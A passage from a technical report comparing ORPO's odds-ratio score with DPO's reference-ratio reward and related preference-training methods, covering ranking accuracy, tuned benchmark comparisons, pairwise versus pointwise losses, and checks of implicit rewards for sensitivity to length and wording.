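The ideal policy ranks the pair correctly when log(α/(1 − α)) is greater than βc. If three out of four people prefer the chosen response, the logarithm is 1.10. The policy then ranks the pair correctly when c is below about 11 if β is 0.1, but only when c is below about 1.1 if β is 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and so preserves more of the reference model's ranking mistakes.

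The researchers applied this to AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair, and tried five values of β between 0.01 and 10:

| Model | Actual, using averages | Ideal, using averages (lowest / median / highest) | Actual, using sums | Ideal, using sums (lowest / median / highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 86% / 98% / 100% | 42% | 90% / 99% / 100% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 87% / 97% / 100% | 42% | 91% / 99% / 100% |
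| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% / 73% / 97% | 40% | 67% / 93% / 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 87% / 97% / 100% | 40% | 91% / 99% / 100% |

Measured against the median, the gap between actual and ideal accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 points. The objective therefore allows much more accurate rankings than these models achieve.

The ideal figures are optimistic, though, because they assume that four people's votes give the true preference shares and that training can use those shares for the same pairs it is later tested on. The models in the table were not trained on the shares for the test pairs, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of generalising to new pairs. The median also depends on which values of β the researchers tried. With a small enough β, the ideal ranking depends almost entirely on the votes, and the ideal accuracy approaches 100% for any reference model.

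Under the same assumptions, ORPO's penalty would reach 100% ranking accuracy. Its expected value is lowest when σ(s_w − s_l) equals α, so the margin s_w − s_l is positive whenever a majority prefers the chosen response. This result is original to this report and leaves out the SFT loss. It shows that ideal accuracy is a poor guide to how accurately a real model ranks responses.

### SimPO against DPO

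In the studies above, researchers used likelihood to score models trained either with a reference or with no preference loss. Meng and colleagues instead trained one model with SimPO, whose reward is βℓ, and another with DPO. They used Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback and scored held-out pairs with each method's own reward. SimPO's reward was consistently more accurate than DPO's.

This is the most encouraging evidence for the odds-ratio score, which also ranks responses by ℓ. But the comparison changes both the model and the score. The SimPO and DPO models have different weights, and their rewards differ in whether they use a reference and how they treat length. The result shows that a policy-only score can beat a reference-ratio reward when training has optimised the policy for that score, but not how much removing the reference contributed.

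SimPO's target margin, γ, may also explain some of the advantage. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, held-out accuracy rose. The original ORPO has no such margin, so it may not reach the same accuracy.

They also compared two scores on the same set of weights, which is closer to a fair test. Among the training pairs that the DPO model's reward ranked correctly, average log-likelihood ranked almost half incorrectly. Training had widened the reward gap on these misordered pairs without giving the chosen response a higher average likelihood than the rejected one. Because these were training pairs, poor generalisation to new data can't explain the result.

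Even with averaging, the score still correlates with response length. Meng and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation (a correlation between rank orders) between average log-likelihood and response length on held-out responses. It was 0.34 for the SimPO model, 0.59 for the DPO model, and 0.82 for a model trained with SimPO's loss but without dividing by length. Longer responses tended to have higher averages in all three. Because the correlation uses only rank order, the odds-ratio score would give the same figures on the same models.

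A test of an ORPO model should therefore include a baseline that always picks the longer response. If this baseline is as accurate as the odds-ratio score, the score may reflect little besides length. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with a shorter chosen response would show whether the score can rank responses correctly despite any bias toward length.

### The accuracy of ORPO models

None of these accuracy comparisons includes a model trained with ORPO. Several sources publish figures for the SFT and DPO rows of the grid, but figures for the ORPO row have to be inferred from those, and the inferences conflict.

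The DPO models' accuracy without a reference probably underestimates ORPO's accuracy. Removing the reference at test time discards part of the reward that DPO optimised in training, whereas ORPO uses the same score in training and at test time. An 18-point drop for a DPO model without its reference is therefore not an estimate of how far an ORPO model would fall short.

However, an ORPO model trained at λ = 0.1 might rank pairs little better than the SFT models in the table above, because ORPO at that setting is close to supervised fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on chosen responses barely improved ranking. A larger λ should improve ranking, but these studies don't report accuracy figures that show by how much.

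Hong and colleagues report a "reward model win rate" for ORPO, which is how often a separately trained reward model gives the ORPO model's text a higher reward than a competitor's text for the same prompts. This doesn't measure how accurately the odds-ratio score ranks responses, because the comparison doesn't use that score. A model could write excellent answers and still give a low odds-ratio score to a good answer that someone else had written.

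Much of the material for the missing measurement already exists. Meng and colleagues trained ORPO, DPO and SimPO models from the same SFT checkpoints on the same preference data, and published their code and models. Each shared checkpoint can serve as the reference for the models trained from it, so the measurement would mostly require forward passes. But their ORPO runs began after SFT, so one-stage ORPO would still need a separate test. Anyone training such a model with TRL can get part of the measurement by supplying held-out pairs and reading `rewards/accuracies`.

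## Choosing between odds-ratio and reference-ratio scores for training

A score that ranks existing responses accurately may not train a model to write good ones. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin γ, the reward's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. Choosing a score for training therefore requires comparing the responses that the trained models write.

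The most careful comparison so far is by Gorbatovski and colleagues, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They trained models with ORPO, DPO and six other methods in the same two stages, SFT and then preference training from the SFT checkpoint, and searched over learning rates and β for each method.

### ORPO with and without a separate SFT stage

The original ORPO starts from a base model and includes the SFT loss, so Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested whether this one-stage setup is necessary. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using the chosen responses for SFT and the pairs for preference training, so the two-stage models saw no extra data. For one-stage ORPO, they tried three learning rates, four values of λ, and one or two passes through the data. The two-stage models had one pass of SFT and one of preference training, at much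 lower learning rates.

The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, for which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo and a correction reduces the advantage of long answers:

| Starting model | Preference training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ORPO with its SFT term (one-stage) | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
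| SFT | ORPO's penalty alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

SFT alone reached 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The standard errors on that benchmark are below one point, so ORPO's penalty alone and DPO score about the same, and both score far higher than the ORPO runs that kept the SFT term. A separate SFT stage helped only when the preference training that followed left out the SFT term.

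The gradient may explain this. The SFT term's gradient, unlike the penalty's, doesn't shrink when the model already ranks a pair well. After a full SFT stage on the same responses, much of the preference training then goes into imitating them further. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

The 14.8% for one-stage ORPO may also be too low. Its best run used the highest learning rate and the highest λ in the search, so higher values might have done better. A very large λ makes the SFT term negligible, so one-stage training becomes closer to training on the penalty alone.

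### Scaling the score with β

ORPO's original penalty has no equivalent of DPO's β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one:

L_OR = −log σ(β(s_w − s_l))

Setting β to 1 gives the original score. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change how a given model ranks responses, but it changes which pairs training concentrates on. In pair A from the earlier sections, the log odds ratio is 0.974, or −0.974 with the labels swapped. The misranked version gets 2.6 times the weight of the correctly ranked one when β is 1, 1.6 times when β is 0.5, and 7.0 times when β is 2. Training with a small β spreads the weight more evenly and continues to separate pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

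A smaller β also shrinks the whole gradient, but the Adam optimiser largely cancels this constant factor because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients.

Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points for Llama 3.2 3B on summaries of Reddit posts, and by 3.46 points, to 28.25%, for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2 instructions. The best β values were between 0.2 and 0.7 for summaries and general instructions, but 0.001 and 0.005 for mathematics. When β is 0.001, a log odds ratio of 10 lowers a pair's weight by only half a percent compared with a tie, so training weights every pair almost equally, whether or not the model ranks it correctly.

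The 3.46-point gain is less secure than it looks, because only one of the 24 combinations of β and learning rate beat the best run with the original penalty (β = 1). Subtracting the gain from the winner's score gives 24.8% for that run. ORPO's three best runs in that setting averaged 25.67%, so the two behind the winner averaged 24.4%, and the β = 1 run must have come second.

### The tuned comparison

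For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on about 208,000 machine-written dialogues from UltraChat and preference training on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They also trained two Qwen2.5 models on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks whose answers software can check without a judge.

The first two model columns below give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two give average success rates in mathematics, all in percent. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses the same log ratios as DPO but a squared loss. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO also use a reference model.

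| Method | Uses a reference | Type of loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Yes | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | No | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | No | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Yes | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
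| NCA | Yes | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | No | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

ORPO and DPO are close in every column. ORPO leads by 1.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B, where the standard errors are about 0.8, and DPO leads by less than a point on the 3B model. In mathematics, DPO is half a point ahead at 7B and the two are practically tied at 14B. For Reddit summaries, DPO won 91.2% of 500 comparisons and ORPO won 90.2%. These results don't show that either score trains better models once both are tuned.

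The AlpacaEval figures are for each method's best run, chosen by its AlpacaEval score, which favours methods with more runs or more variable results. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO had 24 runs, DPO 18 and SimPO seven. Averaged over its three best runs on that model, ORPO scores 25.7%, the lowest of the four pairwise methods. DPO scores 26.2%, SimPO 27.0% and IPO 27.1%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept each method's original treatment of length, so DPO and IPO sum token log-probabilities while SimPO and ORPO average them. If subtracting a reference helped and summing hurt, the two effects could cancel.

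The methods did differ when SFT used little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT checkpoints on 1% to 100% of UltraChat and ran every preference method from each. With 10% of the data, about 21,000 dialogues, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the rest, and at 3% ORPO and SimPO scored below even ASFT.

One possible reason is that a barely tuned model's likelihoods depend mostly on how predictable the text is. DPO and IPO correct for this by subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods, while ORPO has to overcome it through training. But every run used the settings that worked best after full SFT, and ORPO might have needed different ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave the question open.

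### Why the type of loss mattered more

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between odds-ratio and reference-ratio scores matters less than whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, even when the gap between them is already wide.

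On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods averaged 27.7% and the pointwise ones 22.6%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two labelled groups of four, no other gives the first group as large an advantage, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. On the 3B model, the gap was only half a percentage point (p = 0.057).

The grouping is imperfect because Cal-DPO's loss adds two pointwise terms to a pairwise one. Comparing methods that use the same score but different losses gives better evidence. ORPO and ASFT both use the odds-ratio score, and ORPO's pairwise loss did better than ASFT's loss by 7.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 2.0 points on Qwen2.5 14B.

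Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this test in mathematics with two other scores. The score from the AlphaPO method uses a different function of the average log-likelihood. The forward-KL score uses the negative of the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. With Qwen2.5 14B, the pairwise loss did better by 2.4 points for AlphaPO and by 0.9 for forward KL.

But the forward-KL score reached only 28.4% even with a pairwise loss, lower than every pointwise method in the table. A poor score can therefore reduce performance more than a pointwise loss does. The finding that the score is secondary holds for the odds ratio and the reference ratio, but not for scores in general.

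Their explanation is prompt-specific bias, meaning that all the responses to one prompt may score higher than those to another. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves a pairwise loss unchanged. A pointwise loss usually changes. With ASFT at β = 1, raising both scores by a small amount ε changes the loss by about

(p_w + p_l − 1) · ε

The factor is −0.92 for pair B, where the per-token likelihoods are 0.050 and 0.030, but only −0.025 for pair A. On pair B, ASFT can therefore lower its loss considerably by raising both scores without separating them further.

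Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that such shifts use up capacity the model could use to rank difficult pairs. This would matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because easy tasks leave capacity unused and very hard ones require too much for either type of loss to do well. They tested this by training tiny neural networks on artificial pairs. Without prompt-specific bias, all the losses ranked test pairs equally well. With it, pairwise losses did better in medium-sized networks, but the advantage disappeared in larger ones. The evidence from real models is weaker. Scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training with Llama 3.1 8B, as the explanation predicts, but the 3B results were mixed.

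For ASFT, there may also be a simpler explanation. At β = 1, its gradient with respect to the two scores in pair B pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.95 and the rejected one down with a weight of only 0.03, so it is close to plain imitation. At β = 0.1, the value that worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, the weights are 0.57 and 0.41 (leaving out the common factor β). This would explain why ASFT gained far more from tuning than ORPO, 43.4 points against 7.0 on the summaries. But with such a small β, the pushes hardly weaken on pairs the model already ranks well. ORPO's pairwise loss avoids this trade-off because it balances the two pushes at any β.

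The SFT term in one-stage ORPO is pointwise because it raises the chosen response's likelihood regardless of the rejected response's score. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore classify ORPO as pairwise only when that term is removed, and ORPO's poor results with the term fit the general pattern.

These results apply to offline training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Methods that generate new responses and collect new preferences during training might behave differently. GPT models judged the summaries and the responses to AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, but the mathematics results don't depend on a judge. The trained models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

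### The 2024 results for and against ORPO

Hong and colleagues supported their 2024 case for one-stage training with benchmark results. Their Mistral 7B model, trained in one stage on UltraFeedback alone, roughly matched Zephyr β, a good DPO model trained from the same base model with SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Their model scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr β, and 87.9% on the older AlpacaEval 1, against 90.6%.

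They also compared ORPO and DPO directly on small OPT models, with a separately trained reward model as the judge:

| Model | ORPO's win rate against DPO, HH-RLHF | ORPO's win rate against DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO's results improve with model size on both datasets, but three sizes, all small, are not enough to establish a trend for modern models. The experiments also don't test ORPO's penalty alone after SFT, so they don't contradict the later finding that this version works better.

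Meng and colleagues, also in 2024, reported much less favourable results for ORPO. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on ArenaHard:

| Starting model | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat | 14.7% / 7.0% | 15.1% / 10.4% | 21.5% / 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.5% / 20.8% | 26.8% / 16.3% | 32.1% / 21.0% |
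| Llama 3 8B after SFT on UltraChat | 12.2% / 10.8% | 18.2% / 15.9% | 22.0% / 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.5% / 25.8% | 40.3% / 32.6% | 44.7% / 33.8% |

ORPO scores lower than SimPO in every comparison, though by only 0.2 points on ArenaHard with Mistral 7B Instruct. Differences in ranking can't explain the gap, because the two scores put any two responses in the same order when computed with the same weights.

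The way Meng and colleagues trained ORPO is a more likely cause. They started it from the same SFT checkpoints as the other methods but kept its SFT term, the combination that did worst in the ICML comparison. They searched reasonably widely, over four values of λ (0.1 to 2.0) and four learning rates, but had no β inside the sigmoid. The table therefore fairly measures how ORPO's original loss performs after SFT, but it is weak evidence about the odds-ratio score itself.

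The same study's results for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, which also combine a preference loss with an SFT term, are consistent with this. With both Llama models, these three methods and ORPO had lower AlpacaEval 2 scores than all five methods without an SFT term. None of the four uses a reference model, which could also explain the lower scores, but SimPO doesn't use one either and scored highest. The pattern is less clear with Mistral.

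SimPO's target margin, γ, accounts for another part of the gap. Setting it to zero lowered SimPO's score on the Mistral model after UltraChat SFT from 21.5% to 16.8%, only 2.1 points above ORPO. On Mistral Instruct, the score fell less, from 32.1% to 30.9%.

Meng and colleagues found that ORPO did better from an SFT checkpoint than from a base model. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the base model was a slightly better starting point when they kept ORPO's SFT term. The SFT data may explain the disagreement. Meng and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat, which added new dialogues, while Gorbatovski and colleagues ran it on responses that were then reused in ORPO training.

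DPO may also have been at a disadvantage in Meng and colleagues' table because they tried no β below 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results at 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 with Mistral. After this wider search, SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3.8 points on Llama 3 8B in the 2024 table.

The SFT term may still be worth keeping for some purposes. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Meng and colleagues found that almost every method except ORPO lost accuracy in at least one setting. They suspect that ORPO's SFT loss prevented such a drop.

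### What "reference-free" means after SFT

ORPO's score uses only the policy's probabilities, even when training starts from an SFT model, so the SFT model isn't a reference model in DPO's sense. It still influences the result, because training begins at its weights and usually doesn't move far from them. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which also has no reference model, stayed reasonably close to its SFT model in KL divergence. They attribute this to small learning rates, varied data and the tendency of language models to retain what they have learned.

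DPO keeps the reference model in its loss throughout training. ORPO's penalty does not measure the policy's distance from the SFT model, so training for more passes or at a higher learning rate can increase that distance without being penalized in the loss.

At the start of training, ORPO gives more weight to pairs that the SFT model ranks wrongly. DPO weights all pairs equally at its first step because its implicit rewards are all zero at that point.

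Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO's loss can almost always fall further if the policy moves away from the reference, even on prompts where the reference is already ideal. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if minimising such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference is ideal. Their proof doesn't cover the form of ORPO's penalty, but that penalty can also fall further when an already correct margin widens, so there is no reason to assume that ORPO preserves good behaviour any better.

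Staying close to the starting model is not enough to prevent bad results either. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) constructs an example with three possible responses, in which the data cover a good response well but contain very few comparisons involving a poor one. If the poor response wins one of those comparisons by chance, DPO, IPO and SimPO can all learn to favour it. However large the dataset, there is at least about a 10% chance that the resulting policy is substantially worse than the best available one. In a second example, the starting model is already the best available, and a few unlucky labels make it worse. Adding an SFT term to DPO doesn't prevent this. These proofs don't cover ORPO, but they show that neither an explicit reference nor a good starting model reliably prevents errors caused by sparse preference data.

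### Which score to train with

Saving memory is a weaker reason to choose the odds-ratio score than it may first appear, and the saving in computation is also modest. ORPO halves the number of forward passes, but each training step also needs backward passes, which take roughly twice as much computation. If a forward pass on one response is one unit, training on two responses takes about six units without a reference model and eight with one, a saving of a quarter. Meng and colleagues measured a similar saving in time for SimPO, which took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard version of DPO. ORPO's advantage matters most when the policy barely fits in memory and computing the reference probabilities in advance is impractical.

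If a good SFT model is available, ORPO's penalty alone with a tuned β is a reasonable alternative to DPO. The original loss, which includes an SFT term, is harder to justify in that case unless retaining mathematical ability matters more than general win rates. With only a base model and preference pairs, the ICML results support running one pass of SFT on the chosen responses before applying the penalty. One-stage ORPO is simpler to run and may be good enough for a first model. If the SFT stage has to be very small, DPO or IPO is safer.

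Anyone who wants to use the trained model as a reward model later should plan for that before training. DPO's score requires keeping the reference model. ORPO's score needs only the policy, but the settings that produce the best text may make its margins hard to interpret. With β at 0.001, a log odds ratio of 10 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 50.2%, so one can't read the margin as confidence without recalibrating it on held-out pairs.

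With enough computing power for only three or four runs, DPO is more likely than ORPO to get near its best result. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's three best runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 for DPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference model were generally more stable across learning rates and values of β. Their full ORPO search on Llama 3.1 8B took 24 runs of three to six hours each on eight A100 GPUs, or 24 to 48 GPU-days in total.

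## Checking the score on new kinds of responses

After ORPO training, computing the odds-ratio score takes one forward pass per response. Someone with a trained model might use the score to pick the best of several samples, clean a preference dataset or monitor a later training run. These responses will often differ from those in the training pairs, and a score that ranks one kind of response well can rank another kind poorly.

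### What each use requires

Using the score s to pick the best of 16 samples selects the one with the highest average log-likelihood, ℓ, since s and ℓ rank responses in the same order. The choice therefore depends on the score being accurate for the most extreme sample. That sample may be the best answer, but it may also be a string of stock phrases or a response stuck in a loop. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that such a response ranks first. High accuracy on ordinary preference pairs is little evidence against this failure, because those pairs rarely contain loops.

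Cleaning a dataset usually means discarding pairs on which the score disagrees with the label, which requires a highly accurate score. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabeled and the score ranks the better response higher 60% of the time, it will disagree with 60 of the wrong labels and 360 of the right ones. Discarding all 420 pairs removes six correctly labeled pairs for each mislabeled one and lowers the error rate only from 10% to 6.9%.

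Another problem with filtering by the size of the margin is that the odds form enlarges margins for predictable text. A threshold of 0.7 would keep pair A from the earlier sections and discard pair B, although both have the same gap in ℓ, so it is safer to filter on that gap.

A less accurate score is enough for monitoring, where only the trend on a fixed set of pairs matters. But if one strong model wrote most of the chosen responses, accuracy can rise just because the policy has learned that model's phrasing. A second set of pairs, with different wording or from different writers, helps show whether this has happened.

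### Changing the words and keeping the answer

The simplest checks edit a response in a way that shouldn't affect its rank and then recompute ℓ. Take a correct and a wrong answer of 100 tokens each, with invented but realistic log probabilities:

| Response | Tokens | Total log probability | ℓ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | −90.0 | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| Correct answer, five words replaced by rarer ones | 100 | −110.0 | −1.10 | −0.70 |
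| Wrong answer | 100 | −100.0 | −1.00 | −0.54 |
| Wrong answer with 50 tokens of filler | 150 | −114.4 | −0.76 | −0.13 |
| Wrong answer, written out twice | 200 | −114.5 | −0.57 | +0.26 |

The score ranks the original answers correctly, but in the second row, each rarer word lowers the log probability by 4, which is enough to put the correct answer below the wrong one.

The filler could be a polite closing paragraph that offers more help. Its first token has a log-probability of −4.6, because the model assigned a high probability to the answer ending there. The other 49 tokens average −0.2, so the filler averages −0.29. Adding text raises ℓ whenever the new text has a higher average than the old, and here the padded wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. Repetition is a bigger problem because language models assign very high probabilities to a passage the second time it appears.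 The repeated tokens after the first average −0.1, which gives the duplicated wrong answer the best score in the table.

This check requires moving the end-of-text token to the end of the padded response and recomputing its probability. Leaving the token in the middle would make the filler look much less likely than it is.

These edits change only one response in each pair, which tests whether wording can affect the score more than content does. Rewording both responses is a less demanding test of whether the ranking is stable. One example proves little, so either test needs a few hundred pairs and a paired comparison of the margins before and after the edits.

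*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that also works on ORPO's margins. It converts each pair's margin to a confidence with the sigmoid function and measures how much that confidence drops after the edit. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To check whether chance could explain the effect, the test randomly flips the signs of the individual drops many times and counts how often the resulting effect size is at least as large as the original.

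They applied ten such edits to the chat questions of RM-Bench and tested 26 reward models. Swapping words for synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 17 of the 21 models that output a reward directly, so sensitivity to wording isn't confined to likelihood-based scores. Tulu 2 DPO 13B showed no significant drop on any of the ten edits, while SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, another DPO model, failed all five that altered the responses. A score that ranks responses at random would also pass, because its confidence is already at chance level, so the accuracy before the edit has to be reported too.

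### Length and authorship

Length bias can be checked by comparing accuracy on all pairs with accuracy on pairs whose responses differ in length by less than, say, 10%. Accuracy of 62% overall but 52% on these matched pairs would be a warning sign. Accuracy on the unmatched pairs might then be 80% when the chosen response is longer and 44% when it is shorter. With 500 matched pairs, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so a small drop could be due to chance.

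Adding a reference model doesn't remove the problem. *LaSeR* (2025) uses the summed log ratio as a reward and reports it for 32 solutions to one competition maths problem, sampled from a 7B reasoning model and measured against its base model. The reward rose as each solution went on, and longer solutions tended to end with higher rewards. Since wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones, *LaSeR* calls the reward unreliable for choosing between solutions. This is only one problem, but the cause is general, because a small gain per token adds up over thousands of tokens. ORPO averages over tokens, so its score doesn't accumulate in this way, though it can still rise when a long solution becomes more predictable towards its end.

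The score needs two checks on responses from another model. The first measures accuracy on pairs in which the other model wrote both responses. A fall towards 50% means that the ranking depended on familiar phrasing. The second uses pairs with one response sampled from the ORPO model and a better one from elsewhere. A model tends to assign high probability to its own samples, so the error to expect is that the score ranks the ORPO model's response higher regardless of quality.

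### Why implicit rewards depend on particular words

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on wording. It compares DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which multiplies a language model's internal representation of the full response (a long vector) by learned weights to get one number. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same data and Bradley-Terry loss.

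To find the cause of any difference, they derived how a training step on one pair of responses changes the reward of another response, holding the internal representations fixed. For the explicit model, the other response's reward rises if its vector is aligned more closely with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's, whatever words it contains. For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. A matching pair contributes positively if the tokens' contexts are similar. Two different words that would fit the same place often contribute negatively, because raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of "certainly", so training can lower the reward of a good answer because it uses a synonym.

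In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues took 80 prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, with agreement as the chosen response, and wrote a handful of short answers such as "In my view, the answer is yes". Explicit and implicit reward models were both 100% accurate on new prompts with the same answers. When the answers were replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones fell to about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had reversed the order of the paraphrased answers. Testing only on the original answers would not have revealed this.

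Their larger experiment trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds each. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the test responses:

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
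| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH (maths solutions) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models are more accurate than the implicit ones on every version of UltraFeedback, but the table supports the wording explanation less clearly than the small experiment does. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of model, 6.5 and 6.7 points. Translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only 3 for the implicit ones. Most of the implicit models' disadvantage already existed with the original wording. Razin and colleagues attribute that to wording too, since test responses also use different words from training responses, but it could have other causes.

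On maths and code, the implicit reward did as well or better, and the paper leaves the reason open. The test sets have only 200 pairs each, so gaps of a few points between individual rows may be due to chance, but the 22-point gap on RewardBench maths is too large for that explanation.

The explicit and implicit models differed most after training on maths. With 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, both kinds reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, where the solutions came from a different source, the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

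### What carries over to a score without a reference

The reference model is frozen, so it has no gradient and plays no direct part in how an implicit reward changes during a training step. The token-by-token account therefore applies to ORPO as well, with different weights. If ȳ is any other response, η is the step size, and c_w and c_l are ORPO's total pushes on the chosen and rejected responses, then

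Δℓ(ȳ) ≈ η( c_w⟨∇ℓ(ȳ), ∇ℓ_w⟩ − c_l⟨∇ℓ(ȳ), ∇ℓ_l⟩ )

Each inner product breaks down into the same pairs of tokens as before, divided by the lengths of the two responses. When λ is 0.1, c_w is much larger than c_l, so a new response gains mostly by using the chosen response's words in similar contexts and loses little by resembling the rejected one. At that setting, ORPO's score would probably reward resemblance to the training responses even more than DPO's does, though these experiments don't test this.

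Razin and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the policy's log probability alone as the reward. In their chart, this reward does worse than explicit reward models on reworded responses and comparably or better on maths and code, as it did with the reference model included. This is the closest evidence on ORPO, but the reward was a sum over tokens and the loss had no SFT term. ORPO's averaging over length could change the result in either direction.

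For one-token answers and fixed representations, they prove that the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on answers absent from training, because the rewards of two unseen answers start equal and stay equal during training. This result doesn't carry over directly to ORPO's score. Without a reference model, the two answers start with the initial model's ranking, so accuracy needn't be 50%. ORPO's loss does shift unseen answers relative to each other, but the size of the shift depends on how probable they already are, not on which is better.

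Razin and colleagues found evidence against another common explanation for weak implicit rewards, that the model has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. They had Pythia 1B distinguish valid from invalid round trips through a graph with ten points, where a valid trip visits every point once and returns to the start along existing connections. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new graphs, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, yet the model couldn't generate a single valid trip.

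A policy scored without a reference model can also rank the correct answer first yet rarely produce it. If one answer among a million of equal length is correct, the policy can give it twice the probability of each of the others. It then always ranks the correct answer first but produces it only about twice in a million attempts. To reach that ranking, training must first overcome any advantage in probability that the wrong answers started with, because there is no reference model to subtract it.

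### Results on other datasets and on the model's own samples

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a smaller gap on a wider range of preference data. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena data, then tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the same dataset, the two kinds of reward performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of runs, but DPO trailed by a modest 3% on average and 7% at most.

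In a more controlled test, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences. DPO's reward was again less accurate than the explicit reward. This test measures how accurately DPO's reward, which uses a reference model, ranks responses from another model, and nothing in the result suggests that removing the reference would help.

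*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that points the other way. On 500 pairs sampled from a DPO model, that model's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time. With only 500 pairs, the implicit reward's 7.4-point lead over the first is probably real, but its 4.2-point lead over the second could be chance.

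But the comparison favours the implicit reward. The 500 pairs came from a dataset that paired the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward (adjusted for length) out of 16, so each pair had the largest possible gap in that reward. On randomly chosen responses, the implicit reward might have had no lead.

### Building and selecting training data

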